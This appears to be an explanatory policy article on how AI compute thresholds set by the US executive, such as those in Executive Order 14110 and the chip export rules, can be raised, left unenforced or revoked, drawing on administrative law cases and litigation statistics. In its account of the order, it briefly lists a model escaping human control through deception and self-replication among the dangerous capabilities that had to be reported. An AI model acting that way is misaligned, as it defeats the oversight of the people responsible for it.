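# How AI Thresholds Set by the Executive Are Undone After a Change of Government

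## Who sets AI thresholds and how each kind of rule is undone

An AI threshold is a number that determines which models, chips or computing clusters a rule covers. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to report to the government, run safety tests or apply for a licence. In the United States, the executive branch has set the main federal thresholds, so a new president or agency head can loosen or scrap them without a vote in Congress. The two main cases both date from 2025. In January, President Trump revoked the 2023 AI executive order, which included reporting thresholds. In May, his Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, a set of worldwide controls on AI chip exports that the outgoing Biden administration had published four months earlier.

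How hard a threshold is to undo depends mostly on the kind of legal document that contains it. The same threshold can appear in an agency's guidance, a presidential order, a regulation or an act of Congress. A president can cancel an order within hours, but removing a threshold from an act requires a majority in both chambers.

### What the number does, and why it moves

The best-known AI thresholds count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The 2023 order set its reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations, roughly what 10,000 of those chips would perform in a year at that speed. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Other thresholds measure speed instead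 of total operations. The 2023 order had a separate one for large computing clusters, and US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed that regulators can add up across many chips.

Compute is a crude proxy for danger, as its defenders admit. Heim and Koessler recommend it as an easy initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But Heim and Koessler don't think compute should determine which precautions a developer must take, because any threshold will include some harmless models and miss some harmful ones.

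A compute threshold goes out of date and may need to be lowered or raised. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. There are also reasons to raise it, because models just above the threshold may turn out to pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings smaller companies under a rule meant for the largest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to provide some mechanism for updating the values or replacing the metric.

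The main argument for letting the executive set a threshold is that it can keep the number current. A legislature can write the duty to report into law and give an agency delegated power, meaning authority to make binding rules or fill in details, to decide who must report. The agency has the technical staff and can revise a figure without waiting for time in the legislative calendar. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, uses delegated power in this way for chip exports. Presidents can also set thresholds directly by executive order where the Constitution or a statute gives them the authority. The drawback is that the next government can use the same power to loosen a threshold, and both governments can describe their changes as updates.

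Loosening a compute threshold usually means raising it. If developers must report models above 10^26 operations and the agency moves the line to 10^27, they no longer have to report models between the two figures. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold rise in the threshold exempts the largest developers for about 20 months. Because a higher threshold is less strict, the term "statutory floor" is confusing here. A statutory floor is a minimum level of strictness that the legislature sets and the executive may not go below. For a compute threshold, the floor is set as a maximum number, as in "The agency may set the threshold at any level up to 10^26."

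### Six instruments, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

The table ranks the documents that can contain a threshold under US federal law. The entries for regulations describe the usual rules, but export controls, which matter a great deal for AI, are an exception.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Procedure | Speed | Can a court review the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The agency, often on the president's direction | Withdraw the document | Same day | Sometimes, if the change has legal consequences |
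| Executive order | The sitting president | Sign a new order | Same day | Only for a breach of the Constitution or a statute |
| Proposed rule | The agency | Withdraw it, or never finish it | Same day, or by default | Seldom |
| Interim final rule | The agency, or Congress by law | Propose repeal, take comments, explain | Months to years | Yes, including the agency's reasons |
| Final rule | The agency, or Congress by law | Propose repeal, take comments, explain | Months to years | Yes, including the agency's reasons |
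| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Pass a new statute | As long as the votes take | Only on constitutional grounds |

Agencies use guidance to tell the public how they read the law or plan to use their discretion, and it has no legal force of its own. A new president can immediately direct agencies to withdraw it, according to a 2016 analysis by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, excerpted in FAS's *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*. Courts can still block a withdrawal. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the Department of Homeland Security's attempt to end a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. The department had both created and cancelled the programme by memorandum, but the Court found that it had not weighed how far people had come to depend on it.

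An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It can have the force of law, but a later president can revoke it. Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, described one such order in 2008 as something "future presidents have to repeal or live with". The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one requirement through four presidents. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Publication in the official gazette, the *Federal Register*, does not delay an order's effect.

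A proposed rule is hard to place in the ranking because it binds nobody yet. An agency that loses interest can withdraw the proposal or take no further action on it. A court challenge is possible but unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court has treated an agency's refusal to start making a rule as reviewable, but with great deference to the agency. The Court has never given complete guidelines for reviewing inaction, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*.

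The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI diffusion rule as an interim final rule, which an agency issues as binding law before considering public comments. Despite the word "interim", such a rule has the same force as any other until the agency replaces it, and many agencies never do. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, quote a federal appeals court to the effect that the key word is "final". An interim final rule is slightly more vulnerable than a final one in only two ways: the agency has already promised to reconsider it, and a court may find that the agency had no good reason to skip comments beforehand.

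The executive cannot formally undo a statute. Congress can also undo any of the regulations by passing ordinary legislation, refusing money for enforcement, or using the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that gives it a fast track for disapproving recent rules, but each of these routes requires a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) points out that a disapproval under the 1996 act also bars the agency from reissuing the rule in substantially the same form unless a later law authorises it. An agency's own repeal does not create this bar.

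### The ordinary rule: comments first, then reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the procedure for regulations, known as notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments from anyone, answers the significant ones, and publishes a final rule with an explanation. The APA defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so an agency must normally repeat the process to repeal a regulation.

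Repealing a rule takes time. Bowers and Sheffner mention a quick case, in which the Agriculture Department repealed a rule on livestock markets ten months after issuing it in December 2016. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers took until October 2019, well into the third year of a new presidency, to repeal a 2015 definition of the waters that federal law protects.

Courts have limited a new government's options for changing rules quickly. An agency may skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly and do not accept a new government's wish for time to think as sufficient cause. Nor can an agency easily suspend a published rule while it reconsiders, since courts treat a suspension as a repeal. Loosening a rule can still be faster than tightening one. A new regulation must ordinarily wait 30 days after publication before it takes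 effect, but the APA waives the wait for a rule that "relieves a restriction". Once it had dealt with the comments, an agency could therefore put a higher compute threshold into force on the day of publication, but it would normally have to wait before a lower one took effect.

A court will strike down a change of policy that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", under a standard that the Supreme Court laid down in *State Farm* (1983) and refined in *Fox* (2009). The agency must acknowledge that it is changing course, show that the statute permits the new policy, and give good reasons for it, but it does not have to convince the judges that the new policy is better than the old. If the new policy rests on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings, the agency must address those findings. It must also consider people who have seriously relied on the old rule.

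An agency can meet this requirement fairly easily for a compute threshold. Suppose it once found that models above 10^26 operations could help an amateur build a weapon, and now wants to raise the threshold to 10^27. It would have to explain why the finding no longer holds, or why it no longer justifies the burden. A competent agency could take most of its first draft from Heim and Koessler's list of reasons for raising a threshold. Agencies tend to lose such cases when they barely explain themselves, as the Education Department did when it defended a delay to its student-loan rules with what a court called "boilerplate".

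Congress can make a particular rule harder to revoke. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, may revoke one of its safety rules only after finding that the rule is not reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. Without such a provision, the Administrative Procedure Act's default applies.

### Three exceptions that matter for AI

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a president can revoke an order without taking public comment or giving reasons. Courts can still review whether an order goes beyond what a statute allows or, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* notes, violates the Constitution, but an order that only revokes another seldom gives them much to review. The exemption covers only the president's own acts. Revoking an order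 ends any threshold that exists only in that order, but if an agency has already turned the order's instructions into a final regulation, the regulation stands until the agency repeals it.

Export controls are the second exception, and probably the most important for AI, because they govern who may buy advanced chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control work from the APA. The exemption, 50 U.S.C. 4821, *Administrative procedure* (2024), covers the APA's sections on both rulemaking and judicial review, with two carve-outs for penalty proceedings. The APA's own exemption for military and foreign affairs is narrower, because it lifts the duty to take comments but leaves judicial review in place. An exporter who thinks a change to the chip rules is irrational cannot challenge it in an ordinary lawsuit. The exporter can still bring constitutional claims or make the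 narrow argument that an official acted wholly outside the statute. Before amending the export regulations, the president must notify one committee in each chamber and explain why, but that provision gives the committees no power to stop the amendment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the exemption routinely. In September 2025 it expanded its export restrictions to cover the affiliates of blacklisted companies, and in November it suspended the expansion for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 2027. BIS filed that document on a Thursday, and it took effect the following Monday. It stated that BIS had not considered the comments it had received on the underlying rule. An agency that did the same with an ordinary regulation would very likely lose in court.

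The exemption can speed up new restrictions as well as deregulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the diffusion rule and also imposed new licence requirements on chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau filed it on 16 November and it was in force on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The comment period began after the rule had become law.

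The last exception concerns rules that remain law but are not enforced. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs that it had never approved for killing people. The agency declined, the prisoners sued, and the Court held that a decision not to enforce is presumptively immune from judicial review. Justice Rehnquist wrote that an agency has to spread limited staff and money across many violations and knows its own priorities better than a judge does, that it does not coerce anyone by declining to act, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

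The presumption has limits that matter when a government announces in advance that it will ignore a whole regulation. Congress can rebut it by telling the agency when it must act. The Court had earlier allowed review under a labour statute that said the Secretary "shall" investigate complaints and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause. A footnote in *Chaney* leaves open the case of an agency that has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its duties under the statute. Justice Brennan, concurring, added that the Court had not decided what happens when an agency refuses to enforce a regulation that is lawful and still in effect. A policy of not enforcing an AI threshold could raise that undecided question.

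But the gap hardly helps with export controls, because the footnote and the concurrence both concern review under the APA, which the 2018 act rules out. Congress has another way to intervene, though a weak one. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the Commerce Department's announcement about the diffusion rule was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, as the law firm Pillsbury reported. *Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that such an opinion lets Congress use the fast track against an action that the agency never submitted to it. But a disapproval needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and presidents rarely sign disapprovals of their own policies.

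### Ways to deregulate without a vote

Repeal is the most visible way to loosen a rule, but there are others. In a hypothetical case, a US agency requires developers to report every model above 10^26 operations. The examples below are also invented.

- Change the number: the agency moves the line to 10^27, and most of the developers that used to report no longer have to.
- Widen the exceptions: the line stays at 10^26, but the agency exempts any model that a company trains for internal use.
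- Stop enforcing: the agency announces that it will not penalise anyone for a missing report.
- Drop a proposal: the agency had proposed to cover large chip clusters as well, and after the election it never finishes the rule.
- Revoke or rescind: the president revokes the order behind the reporting scheme, or the agency formally removes the reporting rule from the regulations.

Under the ordinary procedure, an agency would have to take public comments and give reasons to raise a threshold, add an exemption or rescind a rule. It would not have to do either to announce that it won't enforce a rule or to abandon a proposed one. Those two actions are also the easiest for a later government to reverse because the text survives, so the next agency head can start enforcing the old rule or pick up the old draft. After a rescission, a later government that wants the rule back has to start over.

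The simplest statutory floor, a cap on the threshold number, would block the increase to 10^27 but none of the other four changes. The exemption for internal models could release just as many developers from the regulation while leaving the threshold at 10^26.

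## How new US governments undo their predecessors' rules, 1981 to 2026

In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed a rule that would have required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court threw out the repeal in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). It is the leading American case on undoing a predecessor's regulation, and courts have judged agencies' changes of policy by it ever since.

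### The seat-belt repeal

The Transportation Department first required seat belts in 1967, but too few people wore them. It then turned to "passive restraints", which work without any effort from the occupant. Carmakers could use airbags or automatic belts, which stay attached to the door and close around whoever sits down.

The rule changed with each government. Gerald Ford's transport secretary, William Coleman, suspended the requirement for passive restraints in 1976 because he expected the public to resist it. Jimmy Carter's secretary, Brock Adams, restored it in 1977, starting with large cars in model year 1982 and reaching all cars by 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the transport department's road-safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

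Reagan's secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the question in February 1981, citing the car industry's economic troubles. In April, NHTSA delayed the first deadline by a year and proposed scrapping the requirement. It followed the required procedure, taking written comments and holding public hearings before it repealed the rule. It explained that the industry's plans had changed. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now intended to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. NHTSA said it could no longer predict much extra belt use, and it did not want to impose costs of about $1 billion for such an uncertain benefit.

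Insurance companies sued. The carmakers wanted the Court to treat the repeal like a refusal to make a rule in the first place, which judges review very lightly. The Court instead held that repealing a rule faces the same standard as making one, because an agency that revokes a rule is reversing its own earlier judgement. It also rejected the appeals court's view that signs of support in Congress for passive restraints called for a stricter test.

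All nine justices agreed that the repeal failed that standard on airbags. NHTSA's objection applied only to detachable belts, and it still believed airbags worked. It could have kept the rule and required airbags alone, but it did not discuss that option in its explanation. Lawyers defending the repeal offered several reasons against an airbag requirement, but the Court refused to consider them because NHTSA itself had not given them.

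The justices split five to four on the belts. NHTSA had survey data on Volkswagen Rabbits, whose drivers used manual belts 34% of the time and automatic ones 84% of the time. It doubted that the result would apply to all cars, because the Rabbits would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were unusual. The majority accepted that the agency could have these doubts but found that it had overlooked the effect of inertia, since an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, while a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip.

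Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought the agency's explanation of the belts was adequate. He also wrote that a change of administration after an election is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules, as long as it stays within the bounds Congress has set. He added in a footnote that a new administration may not refuse to enforce laws it dislikes.

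Although the insurers won, the Supreme Court sent the matter back to the agency and accepted that it had good enough reasons to suspend the passive-restraint requirement in the meantime. The department eventually adopted a new version with a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief in a later case. Carmakers therefore gained a delay of about five years despite losing in court.

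### What later cases added

Some lower courts read *State Farm* as requiring an agency to justify changing a policy more fully than adopting one for the first time. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), a case about swearing on television. For nearly 30 years the Federal Communications Commission had not punished broadcasters for a single, passing expletive. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, it decided that one could be punished. An appeals court wanted the Commission to show why its original reasons no longer held and why the new policy served the statute at least as well. Five justices held that the law requires no such comparison and that good reasons for the new policy are usually enough.

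The Court in *Fox* also did not demand evidence that nobody could obtain, such as a study that deliberately exposed children to indecent broadcasts for years to measure the harm. Evidence about rare, catastrophic misuse of AI is also hard to gather, so an agency could probably justify raising or lowering a threshold with a reasoned prediction. But the Court also said that an agency may not "simply disregard rules that are still on the books". An announced policy of non-enforcement is hard to reconcile with that statement, although the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* against judicial review of non-enforcement decisions may keep the question out of court.

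In the immigration case of 2020, an agency lost at the Supreme Court even under this fairly forgiving test. In 2017 the attorney general advised the Department of Homeland Security that its programme for immigrants who had arrived as children was illegal. The acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it the next day. The programme had protected some 700,000 people from deportation and made them eligible for benefits such as work permits. The attorney general's objection concerned the benefits, but Duke also ended the protection from deportation and did not explain why. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), Chief Justice Roberts compared this to NHTSA's mistake with the airbags. Duke had also ignored the people who relied on the programme. Her successor gave fuller reasons nine months later, but the Court disregarded most of them because they had played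 no part in the original decision.

An agency that repealed an AI reporting rule could easily make the same mistake. It might argue that a threshold of 10^26 operations covers too many harmless models. That argument supports raising the threshold, so an agency that repealed the whole rule without considering a higher one would probably lose. It could then start again and give better reasons, as the Court left Homeland Security free to do. Agencies mostly lose these cases because they acted hastily, and a government with three years left has time to redo the repeal.

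*Regents* is less useful for challenging a decision not to enforce a rule. The government argued that the immigration programme was only a policy of not enforcing the law, and that courts could not review such a policy. The Court disagreed because the programme also gave people benefits. An agency that merely announces it will not penalise AI developers or chip exporters gives them no comparable benefits, so it has a stronger argument that courts cannot review its decision.

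In 2025 the Supreme Court made reliance harder to claim. In a case about flavoured e-cigarettes, Justice Alito wrote for a unanimous Court that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion does not count as serious reliance, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). A company that spends heavily while one government leaves a rule unenforced would therefore have a weak complaint if the next government enforced it.

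### Last-weeks rules and first-day freezes

Outgoing governments tend to rush out regulations between the November election and the inauguration on 20 January. Lawyers call these "midnight rules", and the AI diffusion rule was one of them. The rush makes sense because a new government can drop a draft immediately but normally needs notice and comment to repeal a finished rule.

New presidents respond with a freeze memorandum. Reagan issued one in his second week, and every president since who has taken over from the other party has done so within days. The president or the chief of staff typically tells agencies to send no new rules for publication until a new appointee has approved them, to withdraw any waiting at the *Federal Register*, and to consider postponing, usually for 60 days, published rules that have not yet taken effect. Postponement can affect many important rules, because major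 rules, broadly those with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more, normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. A major rule published after about 21 November is therefore usually not yet in effect on inauguration day.

A new administration takes little legal risk when it stops a draft rule but much more when it postpones a published one, because courts treat a suspension as a kind of repeal. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021), a study of the first Trump administration's record in court, found that the administration's delays of existing rules succeeded only 6% of the time. Agencies sometimes backed down before a judge ruled. In March 2017 the Energy Department delayed efficiency standards for ceiling fans. An environmental group sued that month, and the department put the standards into effect in May. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rescinded limits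 on mercury discharges, then published them that June after a similar lawsuit.

The Congressional Review Act gives a new government a more lasting way to remove a rule issued in its predecessor's last weeks, because disapproving the rule also bars substantially similar ones. Disapproval requires a vote in both chambers of Congress, however.

### How long executive orders last

Presidents can revoke their predecessors' orders without any of this procedure, but they have left about three-quarters of all executive orders in place. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017, according to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the durability of presidential orders.

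In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, the political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017) tried to explain why some executive orders last longer than others. She examined revocations from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates the risk that a president will revoke an order at a given moment if it has lasted until then. In her theory, this risk depends on both features fixed when the order is signed and political conditions that change later. For example, the risk is greater when the sitting president's views are further from those of the president who signed the order.

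Thrower's main effects become weaker when she leaves out a single order from 1986, in which Reagan revoked more than 360 others, almost a quarter of all the revocations in the data. His White House described those orders as obsolete or inactive, so most of the revocations are poor evidence about political conflict. The direction of her finding is still plausible. Obsolete orders also make the figure of three-quarters less reassuring, since many orders survive because no later president has any reason to care about them. An order that puts duties on AI developers and divides the parties is much less likely to survive than the average order.

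### The first Trump administration in court

Davis Noll was litigation director at the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school. From early 2017 to 20 January 2021, she collected challenges to the Trump administration's agency actions. By the end, 278 of the cases had been decided by a court or had ended when the agency withdrew. The administration won 65 of these, or 23%, while earlier studies of other administrations had usually found that agencies won around 70%. When Trump's agencies were deregulating, they won 13 of 79 cases, or 16%.

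| Type of case | Wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 65 of 278 | 23% |
| Environment, energy and natural resources | 34 of 139 | 24% |
| Health | 9 of 48 | 19% |
| Deregulation (overlaps with the other types) | 13 of 79 | 16% |
| Immigration | 5 of 48 | 10% |

Agencies lost most often because they did things their statutes did not allow. Others lost because they skipped public comment or ignored the benefits that people would lose with the old rule. Agencies were tempted to ignore these benefits because official calculations for several Obama-era rules showed benefits far above costs, and an agency that repealed one of those rules had to explain what had happened to the benefits.

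Davis Noll tested three explanations that the administration's supporters gave for its losses. The success rate was 25% in spring 2019 and 23% at the end of the term, which counts against the explanation that inexperienced officials cut corners early on. The administration also fell well short of the usual 70% before judges appointed by Republican presidents, which counts against the explanation that hostile judges were to blame. The third explanation was that appeals would reverse the losses. The government appealed only 38% of its lower-court losses, and by March 2021 it had won reversals in 12% of those appeals, with nearly half still pending. The Biden administration then began dropping appeals or asking courts to put them on hold, which is another way for a new government to undo its predecessor's work.

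The comparison with 70% probably exaggerates the contrast, because many of the earlier studies looked only at higher courts or at disputes over how to read a statute, while Davis Noll included district courts and counted withdrawals as losses. Leaving those out raises her figure only to 26%, so the withdrawals cannot explain most of the gap. The Institute for Policy Integrity's public tally, the *Roundup*, groups parallel lawsuits over the same action and includes independent agencies. Allowing for later reversals, it lists 57 wins and 188 losses, again a success rate of 23%. The institute was not neutral, since it had filed briefs in several of the cases, but the outcomes are public and other trackers helped Davis Noll find cases she had missed. A more serious limit is that most major rules never reach a court, so the 23% covers only actions that somebody chose to challenge.

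Davis Noll excluded lawsuits over executive orders that take effect without agency action, and nonenforcement decisions that courts cannot review. For AI thresholds, these exclusions matter as much as the cases she counted, because the second Trump administration used both methods against the thresholds in 2025. A president who takes the 23% figure as a warning has good reason to prefer them.

Non-enforcement is sometimes challenged, however. During the pandemic, the EPA announced that it would relax enforcement of some environmental duties. New York sued in May 2020, arguing that the agency should have taken public comments first, and in June the EPA said it would end the policy. Davis Noll counts the case as a loss for the government, although the agency's top lawyer insisted that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision.

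### Repeal without comments since April 2025

Trump's second administration tried to shorten the ordinary procedure. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 60 days to identify regulations that might be unlawful. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025), a memorandum of 9 April, lists ten Supreme Court decisions and tells agencies to start repealing rules that conflict with them or otherwise exceed the agencies' powers. Agencies are to do this without notice and comment where the law permits.

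Trump's memorandum relies on the Administrative Procedure Act's "good cause" exception, which lets agencies skip public comment when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Trump argues that comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal, and that keeping a plainly unlawful rule harms the public. To use the exception, agencies need only attach a brief statement of their reasons, but for each rule they flag in the review and do not mark for repeal, they must send the White House's regulatory office a one-page summary explaining why.

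The argument is strongest where the Court has already ruled on the same regulation or one just like it. In other cases, people would want to use their comments to dispute whether the rule is unlawful. In *Regents*, Duke had to accept the attorney general's view that the immigration programme was illegal, but she still lost because she had not considered which parts of it she could keep. So an agency that finds one unlawful provision in a rule would be unwise to repeal the rest without explaining why.

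Agencies have relied most on *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They have less often invoked *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. Just Security's *Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook* criticises agencies for reading these decisions selectively. Some agencies have used *Loper Bright* to rescind old rules without mentioning that the Court also called for "great respect" for an agency's longstanding approach.

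By spring 2026 the results were modest. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found that the administration had eliminated only a handful of major rules in more than a year. The White House's regulatory office reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation in the administration's first eight months, against a target of ten to one. Researchers at George Washington University concluded that the office had "gamed its methodology" to raise the ratio, according to Government Executive (2026), a news outlet covering the federal workforce. Experts across the political spectrum told the outlet that the totals were inflated, but thought the new methods would make further deregulation easier.

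The courts' response is harder to measure because the available counts for 2025 and 2026 cover lawsuits against the administration in general and do not single out repeals under the memorandum. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviews more than 400 lawsuits from that year and finds that the administration lost nearly twice as often as it won but did better when it appealed. Court Accountability, an advocacy group, put the administration's success rate at 41% in district courts, 45% in appeals courts and 84% in the Supreme Court (reported in Above the Law, *How Trump's True Believer Judges Are Warping the Federal Courts*, 2026). Trump's appeals court appointees voted to let his policies take effect 133 times in 2025 and against them 12 times, according to a *New York Times* analysis described in ABA Journal's *Trump's appellate judge appointees have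 voted overwhelmingly in his favor*.

The Supreme Court figure is the biggest change from the first term, when the administration lost prominent cases there over the census and the immigration programme. Many of the recent wins came through emergency orders, which can let a policy operate while the lawsuit continues. Such an order may be nearly all a government needs if it wants to remove a rule quickly.

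The April memorandum would be hard to use against a compute threshold if Congress had clearly given an agency the power to set it. *Loper Bright* accepts that a statute may leave an agency some discretion, and a number within that discretion does not become unlawful because a new government prefers another one. To repeal the threshold, the agency would have to take comments and explain its reasons as usual. The memorandum hardly matters for chip exports, because the 2018 export-control act already lets the Bureau of Industry and Security repeal a rule without public comment.

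## The 2023 executive order's reporting thresholds and their revocation in January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies' work on AI, but Section 4.2 set numerical thresholds above which AI developers and owners of computing clusters had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to give the reporting requirements a firmer legal basis, but had not finalized it by then.

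### What section 4.2 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intention to. It defined these by capability, as general-purpose models that performed well at dangerous tasks or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

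A developer can't know before training whether a model will meet such a definition, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Secretary chose something else.

| What the threshold covered | Default number |
|---|---|
| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models that learn mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins | More than 10^23 operations in training |
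| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

Developers had to describe any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, and how they protected those weights. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, along with any steps taken to reduce the risks. Until the government's standards institute had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication. Cluster owners had to report only each cluster's location and computing power.

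The order set no standard that a model had to pass, and section 4.2 did not stop a company from releasing a model after reporting alarming test results.

The numbers in the table were only defaults. The Secretary of Commerce had to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order did not limit how far the Secretary could move a number, or in which direction. Trump's Commerce Secretary could have raised the model threshold to 10^28 and released every developer from reporting while the order remained in force.

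Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer renting computing power to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The default test here was narrower, because a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also be trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign developer using a smaller cluster for longer would not have met it.

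### The thresholds in practice

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable values in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of 6 is used because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve that prediction.

Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

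Few developers were near the 10^26 threshold in 2024. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released that July, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a developer at Meta's level would have crossed the threshold about eight months later, in the spring of 2025. Outside analysts estimate that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. Trump therefore revoked the order at about the time the main threshold would have begun to cover released models.

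A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical speed, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that speed, so about a month is more realistic. A cluster a tenth of the size, which nobody had to report, could still produce a reportable model in about ten months.

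The order did not specify what kind of operation to count, which could determine whether a cluster crossed the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second. AI chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023 and 2024, performs just under 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. In 2024 xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which falls just short of the threshold in 16-bit operations and reaches nearly double it in 8-bit operations. The order's reference to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" capacity favours the larger figure, but a company could have argued for the smaller one. US export rules avoid the problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it uses.

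The biological threshold of 10^23 operations was a thousand times lower than the general one. About 530 of Nvidia's older A100 chips could perform that many operations in a week at full speed, which puts the threshold within reach of a small company. It also started to matter sooner than the general threshold, since ESM3, a protein-design model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, used about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold.

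### The Defense Production Act and its critics

The government needs a power granted by Congress to compel a private company to report, and Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the main reporting duties. The act is best known for letting the president make companies put defence contracts ahead of other customers. It also lets the president fund the production of critical materials, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains. A lesser-known provision, 50 U.S.C. 4555, lets the government demand information from industry, and BIS had long used it to survey defence suppliers. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

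Biden relied instead on emergency powers for the cloud provisions. In a message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, he said the new record-keeping duties addressed the continuing national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

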